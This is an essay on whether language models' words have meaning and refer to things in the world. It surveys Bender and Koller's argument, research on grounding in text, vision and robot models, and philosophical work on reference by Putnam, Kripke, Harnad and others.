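Current chatbots pass the tests in both appendices, adding three and five and giving sensible advice about bears. The coconut catapult is a better test because A has just invented it. Long software tasks are a similar test, since the program is often new and either works or doesn't. Bender and Koller argued that without meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many replies to cope with new situations. Models cope with many new situations by applying procedures, which is a third possibility besides knowing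 meanings and memorising replies. A defender of Bender and Koller's argument can answer that these models have had post-training, and so have learned from more than form.

### How much of today's training is only form?

The answer is fair, because Bender and Koller limit their claim. They exempt systems trained on data that labels how pieces of text relate in meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They also say that photographs, and dialogues marked for whether they succeeded, could provide grounding.

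By this standard, post-training uses much more than form. A human rating records whether an answer served somebody's purpose, and a reward for working code depends on what the program did when it ran. Many current models also learn from images. The argument therefore applies at most to the pretraining of today's systems, and only when they are pretrained on text alone.

Even pretraining text may not be "only form". Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for a given input, for example that double(4) equals 8. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests. They count this as partial grounding and add that developers would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret the tests.

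The concession weakens their argument considerably, because to a text-only model a unit test is just more text. If unit tests count as grounding, then worked sums, timetables and forum posts in which a motorist reports that a wheel came off presumably do too, and no model trained on ordinary web text has learned from form alone. If unit tests instead count as form, a model can learn some meaning from form. The model probably doesn't need special equipment to do this either, since it cannot reliably predict the "8" unless it has worked out what "double" does.

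Bender and Koller describe one result that would seem to contradict their argument. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. If these systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, Bender and Koller wrote, one would have to conclude either that meaning can be learned from form or, surprisingly, that accurate translation does not require understanding. They lean towards the second conclusion, so they could accept the result and keep their argument. Today's chatbots are not a clean test of whether translation can be learned without translated pairs, because web text contains many pages alongside their translations.

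### What a perfect reader could work out

The computer scientist William Merrill and several groups of colleagues have formalised premise 5 mathematically. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that can ask any number of questions about whether two expressions have the same value in a particular context. The questions are an idealised version of unit tests. From a finite number of answers, the learner must build a representation of each expression that can be used to tell whether it equals another in any given context.

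The learner can do this if each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression. If it stops at "8" for "2+6", it will also stop at "8" for "5+3", so the two expressions get the same representation.

Learning meaning from text alone can fail if the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and prints whether n is less than M. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 100 and the answer was always "True". M could still be infinite or 101, and the program for n = 101 prints "True" if M is infinite but "False" if M is 101. However many questions the learner asks, there is always a larger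 number it has not asked about.

In this proof, the learner fails if it gives one wrong answer about one number. If n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could see only past outputs would also be unable to tell 101 from infinity, so the difficulty comes from learning from finitely many examples and is not specific to text. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

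Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained an ordinary transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text gave five examples of what the program does, each showing a starting grid and the final grid but not the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

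Jin and Rinard then trained probes on the network's activity as it wrote each command, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The simplest kind of probe scored 63% and the most complex 82%. But the network might have stored only a list of the commands, from which the probe computed the robot's position. To test this, they also trained probes to read where the robot would be if the commands had different meanings. These probes did worse, though they should have done about as well if the network had stored only the commands.

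The experiment doesn't refute the Java example, which excludes inputs and outputs. But it counts against the claim that developers must equip a model to interpret tests, because Jin and Rinard used a standard transformer and trained it only to predict the next token. However, their text had a perfectly regular layout, which made the examples easier to use than the scattered unit tests on GitHub.

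Ordinary sentences can carry information about meaning even without explicit tests. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) consider entailment, which holds when one sentence cannot be true unless another is. For example, "All four tyres are flat" entails "The front tyres are flat". Suppose a speaker picks sentences at random from those they believe. After saying the first sentence, they are exactly as likely to add the second as to repeat the first, because both are certain to be true. They are less likely to add "The boot is locked", because it is true only some of the time.

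Real speakers try to be informative and brief. If they always do, Merrill and colleagues prove that x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where p is the probability of a text and $ marks its end. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares saying y twice with saying it once. When x entails y, adding y after x is as pointless as repeating y. Anyone who knew the exact probabilities of all texts could therefore work out which sentences entail which, without ever looking at a tyre.

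Nobody knows the exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a learner that only counted sentences would need about 10¹⁰ of them to apply the test to four-word sentences, roughly as many as in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the formula also needs the probability of saying a sentence twice. People rarely repeat themselves that way, so training does little to make the model's estimate accurate.

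In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, with the models generally giving entailed sentences higher scores than expected. People repeat themselves far more than the theory allows. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 50 sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas the theory predicts at most about 1 in 20,000 for informative speakers.

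On the general test sets, models that predicted text better also detected entailment better, which suggests that learning to predict text involves learning something about entailment. The theory of why this happens needs revising. Merrill and colleagues discovered the reversal only by checking against labelled examples, and the original direction worked better for sentences joined by words such as "and" and "or".

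Entailment is a relation between sentences, so Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still deny that the models have learned what "tyre" is about. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject that standard and argue that much of meaning comes from conceptual role, the way an internal state relates to other internal states. On their account, a model that knows what follows from "flat tyre" has learned an important part of the phrase's meaning.

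### Does the structure of text match the structure of the world?

Relations between words could also help with reference if they match relations between things closely enough. Suppose that a model's vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue" lie 2 apart for red and orange, 4 for red and blue, and 5 for orange and blue. Three paint samples, X, Y and Z, have no labels, but the differences between them are 2 for X and Y, 4 for X and Z, and 5 for Y and Z. There are six ways to pair the words with the samples:

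| Red, orange, blue | Red–orange (should be 2) | Red–blue (should be 4) | Orange–blue (should be 5) | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| X, Z, Y | 4 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Y, X, Z | 2 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Y, Z, X | 5 | 2 | 4 | No |
| Z, X, Y | 4 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Z, Y, X | 5 | 4 | 2 | No |

Only one pairing preserves the distances, so the structure alone shows which sample is red. If all the distances were 4, all six pairings would preserve them, and the structure wouldn't show which sample was which. Somebody would have to say which sample is red, leaving two possible pairings, and then say which is orange, leaving only one.

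Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for such a match with 18 common colour words. They placed the colours in a space designed so that distances correspond to the differences people see, then compared those distances with the similarities between the words' vectors in BERT and two related text-only models. With the words in simple sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement. This means that for two random pairs of colours, the pair that looks more alike to people also has the more similar vectors roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

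The correlation disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, so the match is real, but it is rough. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single vector, scored 0.23. There are about 6 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair 18 words with 18 colours, and a match this loose is very unlikely to identify the right one. The models may encode more about colour than the distances show, because a simple linear formula could predict the colours from BERT's vectors much better. But Abdou and colleagues had to fit that formula to colours with known names.

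Larger models need surprisingly few known examples. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave models small text grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". They showed the models examples of some directions and tested them on others. GPT-3 named the new direction correctly on its first attempt 30% of the time, and within three attempts 60% of the time. Guessing among the eight directions would be right on the first attempt 13% of the time, and GPT-2 models did about as well as that.

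GPT-3 might have remembered grids like these from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the directions. In one version, everything labelled "north" was really in the east, and the other directions turned with it. GPT-3 scored 29% on its first attempt, compared with 8% when they assigned the labels at random. The pattern was similar in a test using 367 colour names and their numerical codes. Within three attempts, GPT-3 was right 34% of the time with the true codes, 36% with rotated ones and 13% with random ones. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

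*Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the colour result as evidence that GPT-3 wasn't using a look-up table, because no web page lists the rotated codes. That seems right, and GPT-3 must have learned relations between the words from text and used them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a similar finding in geography, where models encoded the coordinates of cities and the borders between countries better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones.

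*Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond small, tidy domains such as colours and compass points. It compared thousands of concepts across 14 language models and 14 vision models trained on images. For each concept, such as an apple, the researchers averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of it. They then looked for a rotation that would map these averages onto a language model's vectors for the matching words. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it can succeed only if the two sets of vectors are already arranged similarly.

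They fitted the rotation to about 70% of the known pairs and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 words to choose from. With the best combination of models, the right word was among the 100 nearest for 64% of concepts, among the 10 nearest for about a third, and the nearest for about one in twenty. A comparison using only word length and frequency put the right word among the 100 nearest less than 1% of the time. The match improved as the language models grew.

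The vision model that matched best was trained on images that people had sorted into categories, so it may have picked up some of the structure of language from them. Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to a type of vision model trained without labels, which matched less well but still far better than chance. They conclude that language and vision models resemble each other because both model the world. This is strong evidence against premise 5 as a claim about structure. But it does not pass Bender and Koller's photograph test, because the researchers used several thousand labelled pairs to line up words and images.

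A true version of that test would use no matched pairs. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) treats it as a larger version of the paint-sample puzzle, looking for the pairing of images with words that distorts the pairwise distances least. The number of possible pairings grows so fast that the method can only approximate the answer.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that matching without pairs can work very well between text models. An embedding model turns a passage into one vector, and different models normally produce incompatible vectors. They embedded a million passages with one model and a million different passages with another. They then trained a translator to convert the first model's vectors into vectors that resembled the second model's, preserved the distances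 between passages and returned to the originals when translated back.

They then tested it on new passages in batches of 8,192. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, 82% to 100% of the translated vectors were closest to the correct vector. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, the figure fell to 60% for one pair of models and 1% for another. The structure of text is evidently distinctive enough to line up two large sets of vectors without any examples of matching vectors. But both sets came from text, so Jha and colleagues did not connect either model's representations with the world.

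### Can structure alone fix what words refer to?

Even a perfect match might not determine what words refer to. The mathematician Max Newman raised the problem in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had held that people know only the structure of the physical world. If we arbitrarily assign 2 to a spanner and a jack, 4 to the spanner and a wheel nut, and 5 to the jack and the nut, the three objects have the same structure as "red", "orange" and "blue". Any other three objects would do as well. So the claim that the world has this structure under some relation or other means little more than that it contains at least three things.

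The philosopher Hilary Putnam later made a related argument about language. Suppose all objects are on a circular list, and every name refers to the object after its usual one. Suppose the other words change meaning to compensate, so that "is under" holds between two objects exactly when the object just before the first on the list is under the object just before the second. "The jack is under the car" is then true in exactly the same cases as before, and the same goes for every other sentence. Even a complete collection of true sentences would fit both interpretations, so no amount of text could show that "jack" refers to jacks.

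Russell conceded Newman's point in a letter, writing that he had always assumed experience had some contact with the world in addition to matching its structure. The matching studies can also be defended against Newman's objection, because the researchers did not invent a relation to fit their results. Abdou and colleagues took the distances between colours from research on human vision, and the models could have failed to match them.

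The philosopher David Lewis gave a more general reply, that some relations, such as similarity in colour, are more natural than arbitrary assignments of numbers, and that words refer to natural things and relations where they can. Putnam would answer that the word "natural" can itself be reinterpreted. Lewis held that the world imposes the constraint whether or not anybody states it, so a language model would not have to know about it. Philosophers still disagree about whether the world has such natural divisions.

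Natural relations would still not settle symmetrical cases. There are 24 ways to pair the words "north", "east", "south" and "west" with four directions on the ground, and eight of them preserve every relation between neighbours and opposites. Showing the learner north leaves two, because east and west could be swapped, and showing it east as well leaves one. Similarly, GPT-3 did as well with Patel and Pavlick's rotated compass as with the true one, so it learned which way was north from the examples in the prompt.

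Left and right pose the same problem. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models represent left and right as opposite directions, at right angles to above and below. Swapping left and right would leave those angles unchanged. Reading that the heart is on the left would not help a model tell which direction is which, because the same sentence would be true of a mirror-image person if "left" meant right.

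Premise 5 is therefore too strong as a claim about relations, which text reveals in detail, but more plausible as a claim about what connects those relations to particular things. A few connections may be enough, since two examples fix every direction on a compass. Putnam's argument also applies to people, because the structure of their brain states could be reinterpreted in the same way. If people's words still refer to things, something besides internal structure must make them do so, and many philosophers think it is a causal connection with the things themselves.

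## Do a language model's words refer to anything in the world?

If words refer to things through a causal connection, a text-only model has to get that connection through text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, writing about an older kind of AI program, gave a reason to think this is impossible. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each character you look up is defined by other characters, which are defined by still more. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because you go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching what any of them means.

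A learner who already speaks English might work out what the characters mean by guessing that some stand for rivers or taxes, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. In Harnad's harder version, the learner has no first language. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a text-only model as in a similar position, since it can master the relations between tokens but seemingly never connects a token with a thing.

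Harnad's symbol grounding problem is the question of how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the program itself and not just to the people who interpret them. For example, if ants happen to trace the word "jack" in the sand, a passer-by can read it, but the ants have not referred to a jack.

Whether a system understands is a separate question from whether its words refer to anything. A road sign that says "Paris" refers to the city without understanding anything, and a historian of chemistry can understand "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, although the word refers to nothing. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a system's internal states can be about something even if it has no mind, does not understand language and is not conscious. Havlík (2023) links the two questions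 more closely in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, counting the grounding of meanings as one condition for understanding and arguing that current models meet all the conditions.

### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. They ask Harnad's question about systems that compute with vectors, and they distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding".

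| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | The name "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the system's own perceptions or movements | "Wheel nut" and the remembered feel of a spanner turning one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | A mechanic and a driver settling which wheel they mean by "the back one" |
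| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A garage's chatbot looking up how tight a car's wheel nuts should be |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can connect words to the world rather than to more symbols. A driver's memory of how a spanner feels is another internal state, and something has to make that state about wheel nuts too. An entry in a garage's database is more text. A mechanic and a driver can agree on what "the back one" means only if they can already refer to wheels. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. A model could learn from text alone that "The jack is wet and the nuts are rusty" entails "The jack is wet".

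Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case against sensorimotor grounding is certainly quick. A driver's view of a wheel nut is a state inside the driver, but the nut helped to cause it, which seems to connect that state to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that the daylight helped to cause it too, so causation alone doesn't explain why the view is of the nut. Their own account must also explain why a state is about one of its causes and not another.

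### How a state inside a model could be about a jack

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a model's internal state to refer to a thing in the world. The first is that the state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. The causal chain can be long. For example, a jack slips, a mechanic who sees it happen describes it on a forum, and training on the post changes a model's internal states. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of testimony, instruments and books. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model depends entirely on such chains, which they call a substantial difference from living things.

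Carrying information about something is too common to be enough for reference. A puddle under a car carries information about a leak, but it isn't about the leak and can't misrepresent it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a state in a frog's brain that is usually triggered by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever triggers it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

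The second condition therefore concerns history. Frogs with this state caught flies and left more offspring, so the state persisted because it carried information about flies. That gives it the function of detecting flies, so the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it. This kind of history can also be used to answer Putnam's circular list, because evolution favoured the state because of flies, and the item after flies on the list played no part in that.

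Pretraining also selects internal states, but it selects them for how well they predict text, including its mistakes. At this stage, a state's function seems to concern web pages rather than the cars they describe.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that post-training can supply the missing selection. In a simplified case, judges compare pairs of answers and pick the more accurate one. A common method called direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model to reduce

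loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(a) / P₀(a)) − ln(P(b) / P₀(b))])

Here a is the answer the judge picked and b is the other one. P₀ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this stage, and P is the probability it assigns now. β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier version, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). When β is 1, the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of a and halves that of b.

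Training thus strengthens whatever internal states make answer a more likely than answer b. If a correctly says where to put the jack under a certain car, and the judge picked it for that reason, those states persist because they fit the facts about the car. On this account, they now have the function of carrying that information, so they and the words they help produce are about the car.

The formula also shows where the argument is weakest, because it has no term for the car. The car affects training only through the judge's choice between a and b, and the judge may be wrong. One could equally say that training selects for agreement with the judges, or for answers that please them. Frogs raise the same difficulty. Small dark moving specks that aren't flies also trigger the frog's state, but in a pond such specks are nearly always flies. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether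 the state represents flies or specks.

When a computer can check a model's output, the reward doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. A program passes or fails its tests whatever anybody believes about it. The selection argument is therefore stronger for a model's words about programs and numbers than for its words about physical objects such as wheel nuts.

Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, so it may also seem odd that a comparatively short later stage of training could decide whether its words are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and reference are different things, and that even simple animals have states that are about something. The reply is fair, but it strangely implies that a pretrained model and the chatbot made from it could write the same sentence about car jacks, and perhaps only the chatbot's would refer to them. This is less of a problem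 if pretraining is sometimes enough for reference, as they argue more tentatively. Their best case is a model trained on the moves of a board game, where keeping track of the board helps it predict the next move. A car breakdown forum is much less orderly than a board game, so the argument may not extend to models trained on that kind of text.

According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, models can meet both conditions "even without multimodality or embodiment" (without images or a body). Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on the authors' 2026 summary, objected that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as a car's cruise control, until their internal states guide successful behaviour. One can accept that cruise control has a state about the car's speed without concluding that it understands speed. But then showing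 that models refer would do very little to show that they understand.

In the same summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents. A state that is active when the model writes "wheel nut" might track a feature that is useful for prediction but has no name in human language. The state would then be about something in the world, though not about wheel nuts.

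### Inheriting a name

A different argument starts from words rather than internal states. In the 1970s, Putnam and the philosopher Saul Kripke argued for externalism, the view that a word's reference depends on its history and on the community that uses it, and not only on what is in the speaker's head. For example, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and eventually strangers can use it to refer to someone they have never met.

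Speakers can refer to a person even when they are badly wrong about him. Many people have heard only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he was the first to state the standard axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind stated them earlier. When these people say "Peano", they still refer to Peano and have a false belief about him.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this reasoning to language models in 2024. As Millière and Buckner set out the argument, if ignorance and error don't prevent people from referring, a lack of contact with Peano need not prevent a model from referring either. The model's "Peano" can refer as long as the model counts as part of a community whose use of the name goes back to him.

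Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They stress that, for externalists, a community's coordinated actions determine reference and individual mental states do not. An internalist can say that people use the name "Peano" to refer to Peano, but that the name by itself refers to nobody.

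Baggio and Murphy also object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". This is a good objection because most reference in everyday talk works differently. If a chatbot tells a motorist to "leave the stuck nut until last", the conversation, rather than the history of the word "nut", determines which nut on that car it refers to. The chatbot therefore has to keep track of which nut the motorist meant. A person on a breakdown helpline can't see the nut either, but an internalist will say that this person has a particular nut in mind and will want evidence that the chatbot does too.

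Baggio and Murphy also consider the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna". It is false when a person says it, since Peano taught in Turin, and it is natural to say that it must also be false when a model writes it. They find this view attractive but think it needs qualifying, because the truth of a machine's sentences may depend only on its readers' competing interpretations and not on the rules of a shared language. People correct chatbots as they correct each other, but they also correct misprinted timetables, so the correction shows only that readers take the sentence to be about Peano, which both sides accept.

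Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, questions whether a word's history generally fixes its reference. A well-known case is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. If history alone fixed reference, the name would still refer to the mainland, but later speakers used it to mean the island. Kripke himself required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, so someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon isn't talking about the emperor.

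It is not clear that a model can have such an intention. Millière and Buckner describe several ways round the problem:

- Koch argues that a model's design does the work of the intention, because developers build it to go on using words as its training text does.
- Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that mechanical repetition can pass on reference.
- Lederman and Mahowald treat a model as a cultural technology, like a library, whose output takes its meaning from the human text behind it.
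- Borg holds that a model's words have their standard meanings because the model defers to the linguistic community, although it lacks the "original intentionality" needed for conscious understanding.

These proposals allow reference without a mind, but a photocopy of a page about Peano also refers to him in this borrowed sense. If a model's words refer only in this sense, that doesn't distinguish the model from a photocopier.

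New names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a car out of punctuation marks and name its parts. If it calls the wheels Lefty and Righty, no earlier speaker used those names for those marks. Models that write software routinely name functions they have just written and use those names thousands of lines later. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting a model with beliefs and intentions if that best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind. Both proposals go well beyond treating the model as a library.

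### Is borrowed grounding still grounding?

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models often give correct answers but deny that this solves Harnad's problem. They compare two ways for a person to get from a question to claims about the world. The person can consult what other people have written and interpret it, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. They call the model's answer sound when

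P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_AI is the set of claims the person takes from the model's answer. P_human is the set of claims that an idealised person could draw from reliable human writing. So if a motorist asks about a flat tyre, "loosen the nuts before you raise the car" is in both sets and the answer is sound. If the model adds that the previous owner once lost a nut, with nothing to support it, the claim is outside P_human and counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. An answer can also be sound and false if the reliable writing is wrong.

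In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, the person has an extra arrow running directly to the world, which the model lacks. This arrow represents experience, such as seeing that snow is white. They conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the sceptics on nearly all the facts, including that the model has no direct contact with the world and is linked to it through people. The conclusion that the model's words are not grounded requires a further premise, that grounding at second hand does not count, and the two sides disagree about that premise. The need for a human reader to interpret the model's output does not support the sceptics' conclusion either, because a reader also has to interpret a page written by a human.

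The definition also relies heavily on the person being idealised. When a model proves a new theorem, the theorem is still in P_human, because a perfect reasoner could have derived it from existing mathematics. If the standard were what actual readers could work out, some correct new proofs would count as hallucinations. Under this definition, therefore, no amount of success in mathematics makes a model more grounded.

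In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit reference through language but thinks the debate pictures reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can inspect such a line in another person's head. People judge whether someone is talking about Paris by seeing if that person can answer questions about it, accept corrections and tell it apart from Paris, Texas.

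Rhee therefore replaces the line with a "referential profile", the whole set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social practices through which people use a word to refer to a particular thing. A model has the parts that leave traces in text, but it has no perceptions, memories of events or social responsibility. On this account, reference comes in degrees, depending on how much of a profile there is, and Rhee describes a model's reference as derivative and dependent on language.

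Rhee also asks how a profile can exist in a network. A made-up example with two dimensions shows the mechanism. Suppose that after a passage about Paris and the Seine, the model's internal state is (3, 1), and that the vectors for "France" and "Texas" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives "France" a score of 3 and "Texas" a score of 1. The model turns scores into probabilities in proportion to e^score, which gives 88% and 12%. After a passage about Paris and cattle ranches, the state might be (1, 3), and the percentages would swap. Real models have thousands of dimensions but far more profiles, so the profiles overlap and the model needs the context to select the right one.

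This account is useful for explaining how inherited reference could guide what a model writes, but less convincing about what reference is. Someone who has heard of Peano once, and has the story wrong, has a very thin profile and knows less about him than his biographer does, but both refer to the same man. A large model knows far more about Peano than most people who use his name, so if a richer profile meant more reference, the model might refer to him better than they do.

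### Is a model like someone who knows a name only by hearsay?

Much of the case that models' words refer to things rests on a comparison with hearsay. A child who hears about Napoleon at school can refer to him without having met him, and the argument is that a model can do the same. But the child has met people, worn hats and seen quarrels, and so resembles the English speaker with the Chinese dictionary. A text-only model has learned everything by hearsay, which makes it more like Harnad's learner with no first language.

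Whether a language model's lack of first-hand experience matters depends on whether a speaker can borrow each word independently of the others. If the history of the name "Napoleon" is enough to let a speaker refer to Napoleon, and the same is true of "hat" and every other word, then a speaker could borrow an entire vocabulary. Someone must have met Napoleon for the name to be passed on, but later speakers need not have met anything they talk about. If borrowing a word requires already having some words or thoughts of one's own, a speaker with no such words or thoughts could not borrow any. Human examples can't settle this, because everyone who talks about quarks or Napoleon also has plenty of first-hand experience of other things.

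Kripke's condition gives one reason to think that borrowing a name's reference does require being able to think about the name's source. To mean whoever the teacher meant, a child has to be able to think about the teacher, whom the child has met. A text-only model has never met a speaker. Koch and Pepp would answer that no such thought is necessary. This is plausible for reference, since a careless speaker can pass on a name without thinking about its source. It is less plausible for knowing what one is referring to. Harnad's learner was trying to find out something closer to this, since the dictionary's entry for "river" refers to rivers whether or not the learner ever discovers that it does.

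### What better models could change

Higher test scores cannot settle whether a model's states have the right history to refer to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose parameters match a trained chatbot's by chance. It would give the same answers as the chatbot, but they hold that its words would refer to nothing. They add that even a little further training would begin to give its words reference. A change in how developers train models could therefore affect this dispute.

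Floridi and colleagues recommend better data, tools and checking, which would make models' answers reliable in more situations but would not change the conclusion that the model's competence comes from human experience. A direct link to the world might change it, which is why Harnad wanted a robot with senses.

A model's performance is more relevant when the model introduces a new name. Suppose a model names part of a program, rebuilds that part, notices that the name has become misleading and changes it everywhere. It is harder to describe this behaviour without saying what the model meant the name to refer to. On Lederman and Mahowald's proposal, that difficulty is evidence that the model has such an intention. What a model can do also matters on Rhee's account, because a referential profile includes drawing distinctions and accepting corrections. An internalist could accept evidence about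 what happens inside the model, but would first have to say which internal states count as having Peano in mind.

If a model's words inherit their reference by belonging to the right chain of uses, models did not have to improve for their words to refer. GPT-2 could not reliably add three and five in 2019, but its "Peano" would already have referred to Peano.

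## Do images, tools and robot bodies supply what text lacks?

Most leading models of late 2026 were trained on pictures as well as text, and some can control robots. In 2026 Bender accepted that one can argue an image-and-text model meets the definition of understanding from her 2020 paper with Koller, though "in an extremely thin way". Such a model links the word "dog" with pictures of dogs, so it connects words with something outside language. It can also count the jumping dogs in a photograph, which Bender and Koller thought it ridiculous to ask of a model never trained on words and pictures together.

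For Bender, linking words with things is only the beginning of communication. Her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, gives the example of A, who is wondering whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks she should take the umbrella, and B protests that he never said so. A can tell from vocabulary and grammar that it is raining, but she also has to work out what B has committed himself to, and thousands of pictures of rain would not help her do that. Bender adds that nobody designs machines to make meaning jointly with people.

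Current chatbots can explain what went wrong between A and B without images. Images have no bearing on the rest of Bender's objection, which is about whether a machine can commit itself to anything.

### Harnad's demand for action

Harnad would reject even the thin version, because he thinks recognising something in a picture and naming it is not enough. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) argues that a word is grounded for a learner who can pick out the things it names and do the right thing with them. A mechanic, for example, learns to tell wheel nuts from bolts by handling both, and she finds out she has made a mistake when a nut won't go on. Harnad calls this direct grounding.

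People learn most words from definitions and descriptions, but this works only if they have already grounded the words used in them. Someone who has grounded "metal", "ring", "turn", "hold" and "wheel" can learn "wheel nut" from the phrase "a metal ring that you turn to hold a wheel on", and then use "wheel nut" to learn "wheel brace". On Harnad's view, a language model has grounded none of the words in that phrase, so it can help a human reader ground a new word, as a dictionary can, but cannot ground the word for itself.

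In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a response to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad (2025) estimates that a learner may need to ground as few as 1,000 words directly, since studies of dictionaries suggest that these may be enough to define all the others. He also describes a much harder test, T3, which a machine passes if nobody can tell it from a normal human either by what it says or by what it does with the things it talks about. He says language models pass only the verbal half, and do so by "cheating" with a vast store of text from people whose words are grounded.

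T3 is stricter than a test of whether a word is grounded needs to be. A two-year-old who fetches her cup when asked has surely grounded "cup", although she could not pass for an adult. Based on the figure of 1,000 words, a fairer test of existing machines is whether they have learned by trial and error to do the right thing with about that many kinds of thing.

### What robots can do with the things their words name

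*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, put general language models through a small part of this test. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included watering plants, carrying a box to a shelf and playing a winning chess move. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

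OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models left only five dishes in the rack in total, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

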